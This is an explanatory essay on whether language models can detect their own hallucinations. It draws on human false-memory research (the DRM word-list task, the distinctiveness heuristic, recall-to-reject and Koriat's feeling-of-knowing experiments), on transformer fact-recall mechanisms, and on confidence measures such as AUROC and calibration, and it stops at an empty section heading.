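# Can language models detect their own false recollections the way human metamemory does?

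## False recollections in people and in language models

A false recollection is something a person or system presents as remembered that did not happen, was never said, or is not true. People have false recollections about their own lives, which are often detailed and confidently held. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, make a comparable error, which researchers call a hallucination, when they present a false or unsupported statement as fact. People can sometimes catch their own false recollections through what psychologists call metamemory, the ability to judge the state and accuracy of one's own memory and act on that judgement.

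For many years, the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser remembered how he had heard about the attack on Pearl Harbor. In his memory, it was the day before his thirteenth birthday, and he was listening to a baseball game on the living room radio when an announcement interrupted it and he rushed upstairs to tell his mother. Neisser eventually realized that "no one broadcasts baseball games in December!", as quoted in Scientific American's *Remember Pearl Harbor?* (2016). The psychologists Charles Thompson and Thaddeus Cowan later suggested that he had heard a football game between two teams with the same names as famous baseball teams. Neisser, a great baseball fan, thought he had remembered the game as baseball because baseball meant more to him.

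In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, for Kalai's date of birth. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, running GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title with a year, and every title and year was wrong.

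Neisser eventually realized his memory was wrong because he knew something incompatible with it. To detect its own false recollections, a language model would need a signal, inside the model or in its output, that separates them from its true ones. It would also have to act on that signal, for instance by withholding the answer. This comparison is about function and leaves open whether models experience anything.

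### The word-list task

Nobody recorded the afternoon in Neisser's anecdote. To study false memories in a laboratory, psychologists need to produce them on demand and have a record of what really happened. The most common method is the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) task. James Deese published the idea in 1959, but almost nobody followed it up until Roediger and McDermott (1995) repeated and extended it in *Creating False Memories*.

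The experimenter starts from a common word, such as *sleep*, and makes a study list of the words that people most often associate with it, such as *bed*, *rest* and *awake*. The list leaves out *sleep* itself, which psychologists call the critical lure. In the first of the 1995 experiments, 36 students at Rice University heard six lists of 12 words, at about one word every second and a half. After each list they had two and a half minutes to write down what they remembered, and were told not to guess. At the end they rated 42 words on a scale from 1 (sure the word was new) to 4 (sure it was on a list).

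The students recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about the same rate as for real words from the middle of a list. Any other wrong word turned up on only 14% of the lists, so wild guessing does not explain this. When the lure appeared, 63% of the time it was among the last fifth of the words a student wrote down, and only 2% of the time among the first fifth.

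| Type of word | Rated old (3 or 4) | Sure it was old (4) | Sure it was new (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a list | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related, not on a list | 21% | near 0 | 44% |
| Unrelated, not on a list | 2% | near 0 | 80% |

In a second experiment, with 24 lists of 15 words, false recall rose to 55%. Roediger and McDermott also asked students what recognising a word was like, using a procedure introduced by the psychologist Endel Tulving. Students labelled a word they called old "remember" if they could relive the moment of hearing it, perhaps through the neighbouring words or a thought it had prompted, and "know" if they were confident it was on the list but could not relive hearing it. For lists they had already tried to recall, the students called 81% of the lures old and labelled 58% of all lures "remember", compared with 79% and 57% for words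 that were on those lists. When the students had done arithmetic instead of the recall test, the "remember" rates fell to 38% for lures and 41% for real words, so the recall test strengthened the illusion but did not cause it.

Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists and found large differences in how well they worked. The most effective produced false memories in 60% or more of the people who heard them. Coburn, Dogra and colleagues (2021), in *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, reviewed 40 articles and found false memories after delays of only three or four seconds. Memory for the real words faded fairly steadily. Memory for lures followed a less consistent pattern but generally lasted longer, and in one experiment people still recalled more lures than real words after two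 months.

### Familiarity, recollection and the check on both

The "know" and "remember" labels correspond to familiarity and recollection, a common distinction in memory research. Familiarity is a fast, automatic sense of having met something before, without any recalled details. Recollection brings back details of the particular occasion, and takes more time and effort. Because people also give "remember" judgements to lures, false memories probably don't rest on familiarity alone, and people probably can't protect themselves by trusting only what they recollect. The two main theories of the DRM illusion explain these judgements differently.

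*Examining the effects of pleasantness ratings on correct and false recognition* (Alvarez-Martinez, Sampedro-Vizcaya and Fernandez-Rey, 2024) compares the theories. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store both the exact words and the general meaning of a list. The lure *sleep* fits the general meaning so well that it seems familiar, and people sometimes mistake strong familiarity for recollection. According to activation-monitoring theory, each word on the list activates its associates in memory, and the activation adds up on *sleep*. The error occurs at the test, when a person attributes that activation to the experimenter's voice rather than to their own thoughts. On this account, people may attach details of the real words to the lure, which would explain why they report details of a word they never heard.

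The theories agree that a second process counters the illusion by removing some of the errors. For example, people may reject a word because they don't recall the details they would expect to, a strategy psychologists call the distinctiveness heuristic. Any such process combines monitoring, which is assessing a memory or an answer, with control, which is acting on that assessment, for example by not writing the word down.

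Assessment and control can fail separately. Roediger and McDermott told their students not to guess, which is an instruction about control, and the students mostly managed it, keeping nearly all unrelated words out of their answers. The lures still appeared because the assessment itself was wrong, with students sure of more than half of them. Kalai and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 much the same instruction, and it produced a date anyway. Its replies alone do not show whether assessment failed, because nothing in the model marked the dates as guesses, or control failed, because something did mark them but had no effect on the reply. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the signal as well as the behaviour.

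A definition of monitoring in models should not presuppose an inner observer. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives a workable definition, in which a model monitors its answers to the extent that some internal signal distinguishes the correct ones from the wrong ones. Cacioli points out that researchers who study metacognition in animals take a similar approach. Control is then whatever the model does with the signal. The simplest example is abstention, in which the model declines to answer when the signal is low.

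### Where a model's answer comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a reply one token at a time. It can draw an answer from its weights, the numbers set during training, which stay fixed during a conversation. It can also draw an answer from its context, the text currently available to it, which includes the user's question, any documents, and the reply so far.

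Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, used one task to test recall from a model's weights and another to test retrieval from its context. In the first, they asked models which continent Kenya is in. The prompt does not contain the word "Africa", so the answer has to come from the weights. In the second, they gave models records such as "Kenya has marker dax" and "China has marker fep" and asked which marker came first or second. Knowledge of geography does not help with this task, because the answer is in the context.

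How closely a model's error resembles a human one depends on whether the model is drawing on its weights or its context. When a model gets Kalai's birthday wrong, the error comes from its weights and resembles a person getting a fact wrong. A DRM list given to a model stays in its context, so every word is still available during the test, whereas the Rice students could not look back at their lists.

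Researchers partly understand how a model retrieves a fact from its weights. The standard account is *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied two older models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. In these models, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn (48 layers in GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, or feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Suppose the prompt is "Beats Music is owned by" and the right next token is "Apple". The model predicts that token at the last position, "by", so what it has stored about Beats Music must reach that position. Geva and colleagues found that this happens in three steps.

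1. Early layers enrich the representation of the subject. The hidden state at the last token of the subject's name comes to hold many facts about it, mostly through the MLP parts. Geva and colleagues translated these states back into words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's state yielded *Marvel*, *Ultron*, *armor* and *Stark*. In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the 50 top-scoring tokens came from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

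2. Middle layers carry the information to the last position. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last position to the subject's name, a few layers at a time. In the middle-to-upper layers the block cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which says what the question is about ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. The question therefore arrives before the information about the subject.

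3. Late layers select the answer. Attention in these layers uses the question to pick the matching attribute out of everything the subject's representation holds. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions.

Work on newer models has complicated the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared 17 models and found that in those based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention contributes more to recall than the MLP parts do. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need for the enrichment step, for example to get from "Angela Merkel" to "German" as her mother tongue. They replaced the states at her name, layer by layer, with states from the same prompt about Bill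 Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". Usually a few layers with gaps between them were enough, and for most facts a second, deeper set of layers was also sufficient. So one cannot tell whether a fact is present by looking in a single place.

The last step can also fail when the earlier ones have succeeded. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about topics such as people and books. In a substantial fraction of the failures, they could decode the start of the right answer from the middle layers, but the model produced a different token. They then raised the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's successes. In most of the models, this corrected the first token for a majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. These failures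 only partly resemble the tip-of-the-tongue state in people, because a person in that state usually knows that the word is missing, while these models gave a different one.

None of the three steps checks whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with Barack Obama, whose name occurs very often near "Chicago" in training text. That association gives a correct ending to "Barack Obama studied in the city of". It can also lead a model to answer "Chicago" after "Barack Obama was born in the city of", where the right answer is Honolulu. To catch the error, a model needs evidence other than the strength of the association.

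### Scoring a signal

Researchers have proposed many signals that might provide such evidence, and they need a common way to evaluate them. The most useful measure for this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong ones, with scores of 0.8 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in three of the four correct-wrong pairs, all except 0.7 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tied pair counts as half. A signal that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

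Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size, with zero as the best possible score.

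A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help identify its errors. In an example from Cacioli, Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. But its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5 and no confidence threshold can separate them. Model B is right on 80% of questions, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, which is poor. A user who took the 60% literally would expect most of those answers to be right, but all of them are wrong. Yet its AUROC is 1, and abstaining below 80% confidence would remove every error.

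The same calculation can be done for people, using the proportions that Roediger and McDermott published for their first experiment. Here the AUROC is how often a student would rate a word from the list above a word that was not on it. It is about 0.96 when the unlisted words are unrelated to the list, but about 0.58, not far above guessing, when they are the critical lures. The same students used the same scale in the same test. An overall AUROC for their metamemory would therefore depend mainly on how many lures the test included, just as a language model's AUROC depends on which kinds of wrong answer are included.

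## How people reject false memories

The students in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment could hardly tell the critical lures from the words they had heard. People do much better when they have something to check a memory against. They may recall something that rules the memory out (recall-to-reject), or reject it because details they would expect to remember are missing (the distinctiveness heuristic). They may also reject a supposed fact because they know nothing about it and think they would if it were true (the lack-of-knowledge inference). All three strategies depend on what a search of memory finds, whereas some other judgements depend on how easily an answer comes to mind.

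### Recalling something incompatible

Suppose a student in a memory experiment sees *basil* on the test, and it seems familiar. The student then recalls *parsley*, *rosemary* and *thyme* from the study list. The list had only three words from each category, so *basil* cannot have been on it. *Two types of recollection-based monitoring in younger and older adults* (Gallo, Bell and colleagues, 2006) uses this example to explain recall-to-reject, in which a person can reject a candidate memory, however familiar it seems, because it is logically inconsistent with what they recall.

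Rejecting a memory this way requires both a recollection and a rule that makes the recollection evidence against the candidate. Without the rule of three words per category, remembering *parsley* would not be a reason to reject *basil*. For Neisser, the rule was that nobody broadcasts baseball in December.

People can prepare for the check while studying. Gallo and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers warned people about the DRM illusion before they studied the word lists. Some worked out the missing word as they studied, made a mental note that it was missing, and used that memory to reject the word at the test. Better memory for the list also helps. Hege and Dodson (2004), in *Why distinctive information reduces false memories*, cite an experiment in which people falsely recognised fewer lures after studying the lists three times instead of once, perhaps because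 they knew the lists well enough to notice what was not on them.

Outside the laboratory, people can hold a false memory for years before they find evidence against it. *Escape from illusion* (Dodson, Koutstaal and Schacter, 2000) describes a man who remembered people calling one night to commiserate with him. He believed this for several years, until he asked them and none of them remembered calling. He eventually concluded that he had been out having a few beers that night. Their answers had made his memory doubtful, but if he had been out, it had to be false.

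### Missing details

People can also reject a memory without recalling anything that contradicts it. Schacter, Israel and Racine (1999) named this strategy the distinctiveness heuristic in *Suppressing False Recognition in Younger and Older Adults*. Using DRM lists, they found that people who had seen a picture with each spoken word falsely recognised far fewer lures than people who had seen the word in print instead. On their account, people who studied pictures expect to remember a picture for each studied word. If the lure *sleep* seems familiar but they remember no picture with it, they conclude that it was not on the list. People who studied only words don't expect to remember a picture, so they can't use its absence to reject the lure.

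Dodson and Schacter (2001), in *If I had said it I would have remembered it*, tested whether saying words aloud helps people reject false memories, as pictures do. In their first experiment, 42 Harvard students studied 16 lists of 15 words on a screen. One group read each word aloud and the other heard it through headphones. The listeners later called 72% of the lures (related words that were not on the lists) old, about the same as for the studied words (71%). The speakers called only 51% of the lures old, compared with 76% of the studied words. Both groups called 16% of unrelated new words old, so the speakers were not simply more reluctant to say "old". On a sensitivity measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the listeners scored 0.50 at telling studied words from lures, and the speakers scored 0.69.

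Speaking might instead have helped by improving memory for the lists. A student who remembered saying *tired*, *bed* and *dream*, but not *sleep*, could have worked out that *sleep* was missing. Dodson and Schacter therefore ran a second experiment in which 27 students each said eight lists aloud and heard another eight. Better memory for the spoken lists should still have helped students reject the lures related to those lists. The heuristic of expecting to remember saying a word should no longer have helped, because a word they didn't remember saying could have come from a list they heard. The students said they had studied 58% of the lures related to spoken lists and 57% of those related to heard lists, which fits the heuristic.

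Both figures are also well below the 72% for listeners in the first experiment. Dodson and Schacter think the students kept trying to use the heuristic even though it no longer separated old words from new ones.

### What people expect to remember

Word lists make this hard to study, because using the heuristic on some lists and not others requires remembering how each list appeared. In *When False Recognition Meets Metacognition*, Dodson and Schacter (2002) instead used unrelated words and made new ones seem familiar by repeating them during the test. Students first counted the syllables in 60 items, without knowing a memory test would follow. The test showed the names of those items once each and 60 new words twice each, the second time after 4, 12, 24 or 48 other words. The researchers told the students about the repetitions and asked them to call a new word new both times.

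Only new words were repeated during the test, so a student who recalled seeing a word earlier in the test could be certain they had not studied it. This strategy is called recall-to-reject, and it probably explains most correct rejections after short gaps. After long gaps, students often forgot the earlier appearance, but the word still seemed familiar. Students who had studied only words mistook 16% of new words for studied ones the first time and 32% when the words were repeated after 48 others. Students who had studied only pictures did so for 11% and 16%. The two groups recognised nearly the same share of studied items (72% and 71%), so the pictures had not improved memory overall.

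When half of the items were pictures instead of all of them, the error rate rose only from 15% to 22%. In a second experiment, showing a quarter of the items as pictures was enough to reduce errors, but showing a tenth was not. The students who saw a quarter of the items as pictures also recognised fewer studied items than those who saw only words (58% against 72%), so some of their improvement may have come from being more cautious overall.

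The third experiment tested the effect of expectation alone. Two groups of 20 students studied the same mixture, with 25 items as pictures and 50 as words. Both then took a test whose old items all came from those 50 words. The researchers told one group, truthfully, that the test would leave out the pictured items, and told the other, falsely, that it would cover everything. A third group studied only words. The table gives the share of each kind of word that students called old.

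| Group | New word, first time | Repeated after 24 words | Repeated after 48 words | Studied word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied words only | 28% | 35% | 44% | 63% |
| Studied a mixture, expected a test on everything | 21% | 20% | 22% | 55% |
| Studied a mixture, expected a test on words only | 21% | 31% | 31% | 57% |

Repetition had almost no effect on students who expected the pictured items to appear on the test. Students who knew these items would not appear made about ten percentage points more errors on repeated words. The two groups differed only in what the researchers told them after the study phase, so what they had stored cannot explain this result. Expecting pictorial detail was enough to reduce false recognition, even though none of the studied words on the test had a picture to recall. The expectation had some basis, since a third of the study list consisted of pictures.

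The two groups recognised the studied words at nearly the same rate, which is puzzling because a student who rejected every word that brought back no picture would also have rejected the studied words. Dodson and Schacter infer that people can apply the heuristic to some items and not others. They suggest that people use it when a word seems familiar but they cannot recollect where they encountered it.

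A fourth experiment tested whether the spoken names that came with the pictures had helped. After a gap of 48, students who both saw and heard words called 31% of new words old, about the same as those who only saw them (30%). The figure was 18% for pictures with spoken names.

### Not knowing as evidence

People use the same kind of reasoning about facts and about events in their own lives. Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, and explained, "It's not something that one would forget." He found nothing in his memory either way, judged that he would remember such a meeting, and concluded that it had not happened.

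Gentner and Collins thought the strength of this inference should depend on how important the fact is and how much the person knows about the subject. Someone who cannot remember meeting an undersecretary in the diplomatic corps may well have forgotten the meeting. An expert in foreign affairs would be more likely to remember it, so the expert's failure to remember is better evidence that no meeting took place.

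In one experiment, 14 students read ten short scenarios and rated how likely an event was, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, a person has seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that the person had ever seen a robin. In another version, a niece remembers seeing an oriole and a starling but does not remember seeing a robin.

On average, ratings fell from 1.26 to −0.78 when the memory was missing. They fell further for important or memorable things, such as the robin (2.39 to −0.97), than for less memorable ones, such as a wren (0.12 to −0.59). As predicted, ratings were also lower when an expert could not remember the event (−1.46 on average) than when someone who knew little about the subject could not (−0.10, close to neutral).

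The students judged other people's memories because Gentner and Collins could not easily vary what the students themselves knew. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what people believe about memory, but only indirect evidence that they reason this way about their own. Other research that Gentner and Collins cite provides more direct evidence. In one experiment, people who had studied a list of words rejected new words more confidently when the words were memorable. In another, people who had been in a room were most confident in rejecting objects that would have stood out there.

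### How much an absence is worth

Both the distinctiveness heuristic and the lack-of-knowledge inference treat an absence as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is. Let *p* be the probability, before searching memory, that a person studied the word. Let *h* be the chance of recalling a picture if they did study it, and *f* the chance of seeming to recall one if they did not. If no picture comes to mind, then:

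P(studied | nothing recalled) = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the chance that the person studied the word but failed to recall its picture. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that they never studied the word and correctly recalled nothing.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.05. If *h* is 0.8, because pictures usually come back, then failing to recall a picture lowers the probability that the person studied the word to 0.17. If *h* is 0.3, the probability falls only to 0.42, which is a weak reason to reject the memory. If *h* equals *f*, the probability stays at 0.5. Someone who believes their *h* is 0.8 when it is really 0.3 will reject many true memories.

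Strong familiarity can outweigh the evidence that a word is new. If a lure seems so familiar that *p* starts at 0.9, an *h* of 0.8 lowers the probability only to 0.65, and the person should still call the word old. In recall-to-reject, by contrast, the person recalls something that could not be true if they had studied the word. If both the recollection and the rule are right, the probability falls to zero whatever *p* was.

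The formula also helps interpret the experiments with mixed lists. Suppose people recall 80% of pictures, but only a quarter of the items were pictures. Then *h* for an average item is 0.2, and with *p* at 0.5, failing to recall a picture lowers the probability only to 0.46. On these numbers, the students who saw a quarter of the items as pictures gave too much weight to not recalling one. The students who knew that the test left out the pictured items did better, because *h* had dropped to almost zero for them and they largely stopped using the heuristic.

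For a fact, *h* is the chance that a person would know it if it were true, which depends on the fact's importance and the person's expertise. For a language model, *h* would be the chance that the model can retrieve a fact of that kind if its training text contained it. If a model retrieves nothing about either claim, it has more reason to doubt that a famous scientist won a Nobel Prize than to doubt an obscure person's supposed birthday.

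So the reasoner needs a good estimate of *h*, which is knowledge about their own memory and part of what the cognitive scientist Matan Mazor calls a self-model. Gentner and Collins tested whether people base this estimate on how many similar things they can remember, treating a long list as a sign of expertise. In a second experiment, again with 14 students, the person in the scenario remembered either two or five similar items, such as zoo animals. If people do judge expertise this way, failing to remember an elephant should have lowered ratings more when the person remembered five other animals. Instead, a missing memory lowered the average rating by 1.32 points with two items and only 0.63 with five. Gentner and Collins suspect that the longer lists drew attention to how likely the event was and away from what the person knew. Their experiments did not show how people estimate their own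 expertise.

### Weaker lures as a rival explanation

Pictures might also reduce false memories without any reasoning at the test. People who study pictures may attend to each item's features and pay less attention to what the items have in common. The lure would then seem less familiar, and people would have fewer false memories to reject. Hege and Dodson call this the impoverished relational-encoding account, where encoding means storing something in memory during study.

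In a test of the heuristic, 42 students heard six lists of 12 words. One group saw a picture with each word, and the other saw the word in print. Afterwards the students were asked to write down the studied words and any related ones that came to mind, so they had no reason to hold back lures, the related words that weren't on the lists. If the heuristic fully explained the benefit of pictures, both groups should have written down the lures equally often. But the picture group wrote down 34% of them and the word group 66%, so the pictures had made the lures less likely to come to mind.

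The students then ticked the items they thought they had really studied. Across this and a second experiment, the picture group ticked 29% of the lures they had written down and the word group 45%, while both groups ticked about 85% of the real items. The picture group was better at rejecting lures that had come to mind, as one would expect if they used the heuristic. Hege and Dodson conclude that both explanations are partly right. They also acknowledge that the lures might have seemed less familiar to the picture group, which would explain this difference without the heuristic.

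In the second experiment, some students received the usual instruction to write down only what they had studied. The advantage of students with pictures was no larger under this instruction, though it should have been if they were using the heuristic to hold back lures. Hege and Dodson suggest that people may not use the heuristic spontaneously in recall because they have to produce a word and then keep it in mind while they check it, and producing it seems to complete the task. This limit is relevant to a comparison with language models, which usually have to produce an answer rather than judge one they are shown.

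The case for the heuristic is stronger for recognition. Gallo and colleagues point out that pictures often reduce false recognition of unrelated words too, which weaker links between list items cannot explain. Dodson and Hege (2005), in *Speeded retrieval abolishes the false memory suppression effect*, found that the benefit disappeared when people had to decide quickly, for example within a second of seeing the word. This suggests that people use a strategy that takes time, because a lure that was simply less familiar should have been easier to reject at any speed. The best evidence is still the 2002 experiment in which two groups studied the same items and differed only in their instructions.

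An older dispute concerns whether people judge the memorability of individual items. Strack and Bless (1994), in *Memory for Nonoccurrences*, proposed that people reject an item if it seems memorable but they have no clear memory of it. In their experiment, people studied many items of one kind, such as tools, along with a few that stood out. They were less likely to falsely recognise a new item that would have stood out, such as a bouquet of flowers, than a new tool. But a bouquet is also less similar to the studied tools, so it may have seemed less familiar. Rotello (1999), in *Metacognition and Memory for Nonoccurrence*, found no sign of the strategy in four experiments. How salient an item seemed did not predict whether people rejected it, and instructions designed to change the strategy had no effect.

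Dodson and Schacter (2001) defend the distinctiveness heuristic against the explanation that saying words aloud protected students only by making the lures less similar to what they had stored. If that were the case, speaking should also have changed how well students recognised the studied words, but in the first experiment, sensitivity for those words was nearly the same after speaking (0.86) and hearing (0.84). Ghetti's *Memory for nonoccurrences* (2003) reports two experiments that support a memorability strategy. Salience affected how well people rejected new items, and its effect varied with age, which suggests that the strategy may develop as people grow up.

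These results may conflict less than they seem to. Rotello's experiments are evidence against the idea that people judge the memorability of each test item separately. Explaining the experiments with pictures and speech requires only a general expectation about the whole study session, such as "I would remember a picture". People could well have that expectation without rating the memorability of every word.

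### Both routes in one test

Recall-to-reject and the distinctiveness heuristic depend on opposite results of a memory search, so looking for one kind of evidence might interfere with using the other. Gallo and colleagues tested both at once with 56 younger adults (average age 19) and 56 older adults (average age 72). Everyone heard ten lists of related words, accompanied by either pictures or printed words. The researchers then warned them about lures, showed them a "helper list" of ten related words that had not been on the study lists, and asked them to remember these as "not studied".

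People could reject a lure from the helper list by recalling that it had appeared there. They could reject other lures because they didn't remember the details they would expect from a studied word, but only if they had studied pictures. The picture group's helper list also had pictures, so recalling a picture could not by itself show that a word came from the study lists.

Younger adults used both routes. They falsely recognised 46% of critical lures that were not on the helper list and 31% of those that were. Across all critical lures and unrelated control words, the picture group made fewer errors than the word group (26% against 34%). Pictures made little difference for words on the helper list (30% against 33%), as expected if the heuristic depends on failing to remember a picture.

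Besides critical lures, the helper list included some words only weakly related to the study lists, and this made people more likely to falsely recognise those words. Younger adults falsely recognised 14% of such words when they were not on the helper list and 31% when they were. Seeing the words there had made them familiar, and people sometimes forgot where they had seen them. Recall-to-reject can therefore increase false recognition if a person remembers the words in a warning but forgets that it was a warning.

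The helper list did not help older adults, who falsely recognised 51% of the critical lures on it and 47% of those not on it. They correctly recognised 72% of the words they had studied, so they were not ignoring the instructions, but many said afterwards that the list was more confusing than helpful. Pictures did not help them either.

This second failure was unexpected. Schacter and colleagues had found that older adults could use the heuristic with word lists, and Dodson and Schacter (2002), in *Aging and Strategic Retrieval Processes*, found the same with repeated new words. Gallo and colleagues suggest that older adults put so much effort into remembering the helper list, which was the less useful check, that they did not look for missing pictures. They could not rule out that older adults had stored the pictures less well, but the result was the same when they compared subgroups who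 recognised studied items equally well.

### When the evidence itself is poor

Both heuristics based on absence work only when false memories lack detail, and some false memories are detailed. After a recall test, Roediger and McDermott's students said they could relive hearing the lures about as often as they said this of the real words. If a person looks for this sense of reliving, *h* and *f* are about equal, so its absence doesn't help them identify a false memory. Pictures and speech helped in the later experiments because they gave people a more specific detail to look for, one that the lures less often seemed to have.

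In Alzheimer's disease, true memories lack detail as well. In *Metacognition and False Recognition in Alzheimer's Disease*, Budson, Dodson and colleagues (2005) gave the test with repeated new words to 36 patients, most with mild to moderate impairment, and 32 healthy older adults, and asked them whether each word had been in the study phase. Some new words reappeared immediately, and others after 4 or 24 other words.

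In the patients, recall-to-reject failed after a very short gap. Those who had studied words wrongly said "yes" to 48% of new words and to 49% of new words that were repeated immediately. When four other words came in between, the rate rose to 76%. Healthy older adults who had studied words said "yes" to 16% of repeated words at that gap.

Studying pictures lowered errors in both groups, but with very different effects on true memories.

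| Group | Studied words, word group | Studied words, picture group | New words repeated after 24, word group | New words repeated after 24, picture group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | 82% | 92% | 18% | 7% |
| Patients with Alzheimer's disease | 76% | 52% | 78% | 53% |

The healthy adults rejected more false memories while keeping the true ones, but the patients rejected more of both. Patients who had studied pictures said "yes" about equally often to studied words and to new words repeated after 24 others. Budson and colleagues conclude that patients can still adopt a strategy based on what they expect to remember, but that their poor memory limits how well it works. In an earlier experiment by Budson and others with lists of related words, pictures did not reduce patients' false recognition, possibly because they reinforced the general meaning of the lists.

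The patients could still hold back an answer (control), but they could no longer judge which answers to hold back (monitoring). They could probably recall few of the pictures they had seen, so *h* was low. Failing to recall a picture was therefore weak evidence that a word was new, but they acted as if it were strong evidence.

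## How ease of retrieval and familiarity affect human confidence

People also judge a memory by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call retrieval fluency. An answer that comes at once seems more trustworthy than one that takes a long search. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the token log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a piece of text it produced. In people, fluency is usually a good guide, because true memories tend to come to mind more easily than false ones. But other things can also make an answer come easily, and people often don't notice them.

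### Why people have to infer what they know

Someone who can't recall an answer, such as a name, may still be sure that they know it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. People who fail to recall an answer can predict better than chance whether they will be able to pick it out of a list.

J. T. Hart, who pioneered the study of these judgements in the 1960s, thought people had an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer disk's directory, which lists file names so that a user can check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned, and it would still work when a search failed or turned up a wrong answer.

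Koriat argues that people judge whether they know something by what a memory search turns up, because they have no directory of what their memory contains. The search might produce a few letters of a name, a rough idea of its meaning, or associations with the words in the question. People may also rely on general beliefs about what they know, such as "I know very little about South Africa", an example from Koriat (1995). On Koriat's accessibility account, the feeling of knowing depends mainly on how much comes to mind and how easily, whether or not it is correct. A person who recalls wrong letters usually can't tell that they are wrong, so those letters strengthen the feeling too.

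Earlier experiments could not test this claim because they counted only correct fragments. In a 1973 experiment, people memorised three letters at a time. They expected to recognise the letters in 32% of cases when they had recalled none correctly, and in 73% when they had recalled two. But they had to name three letters every time, so they always produced the same amount of information. If the number of correct letters affected their judgements, they must already have had some idea of which letters were correct, and the experiment did not show how.

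### Koriat's experiment with letters

In Koriat's first experiment, 30 students at the University of Haifa saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second each. After each string, they named the colours of words on a screen for about 18 seconds, then reported as many of the letters as they could. They were allowed to leave letters out, and to discourage guessing, Koriat gave them a point for each correct letter but nothing for that string if any letter was wrong. They then rated their chance of recognising the string from 0 to 100 and tried to pick it out of eight strings.

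| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | Strings recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

Koriat then compared trials with equal numbers of correct letters. Students who had reported more wrong letters gave higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognised fewer strings in 15 of 19. Wrong letters therefore raised students' confidence when they should have lowered it. On two trials, a student reported all four letters of the previous string instead of the current one, and the average rating was 90.

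The ratings still predicted recognition fairly well, because 89% of the letters that students reported were correct. Koriat also checked whether the students' ratings predicted later recognition better than a count of the letters they had reported. For the 27 students he could compare, the ratings scored 0.51 and the letter count scored 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. An observer who only counted letters would have done at least as well as the students, which is hard to explain if the students could consult an internal directory.

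Correctness did make some difference. When students reported four letters, their ratings averaged 89 if all were right and 82 if some were wrong. Koriat's second experiment suggests that students were responding to how easily the letters came to mind. He gave 24 students strings of five letters and timed how long they took to start answering. Among reports with the same number of letters, students generally started sooner on fully correct ones, and they gave slightly higher ratings after a fast start than after a slow one (43 against 39).

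Koriat used letter strings partly because people can't reason about whether a letter is plausible, but letter strings are an artificial test. His third experiment used meanings. Another 24 students learned Hebrew translations of made-up "Somali" words. When they could not recall a translation, they could judge its meaning as good or bad, or decline to answer. When they chose, they were right 67% of the time. Their average feeling of knowing was 50 when they chose correctly, 47 when they chose wrongly and 35 when they declined. The feeling therefore depended far more on having an impression of the word than on whether the impression was right. The ratings hardly predicted recognition in this experiment, which Koriat had not expected.

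### Familiar questions

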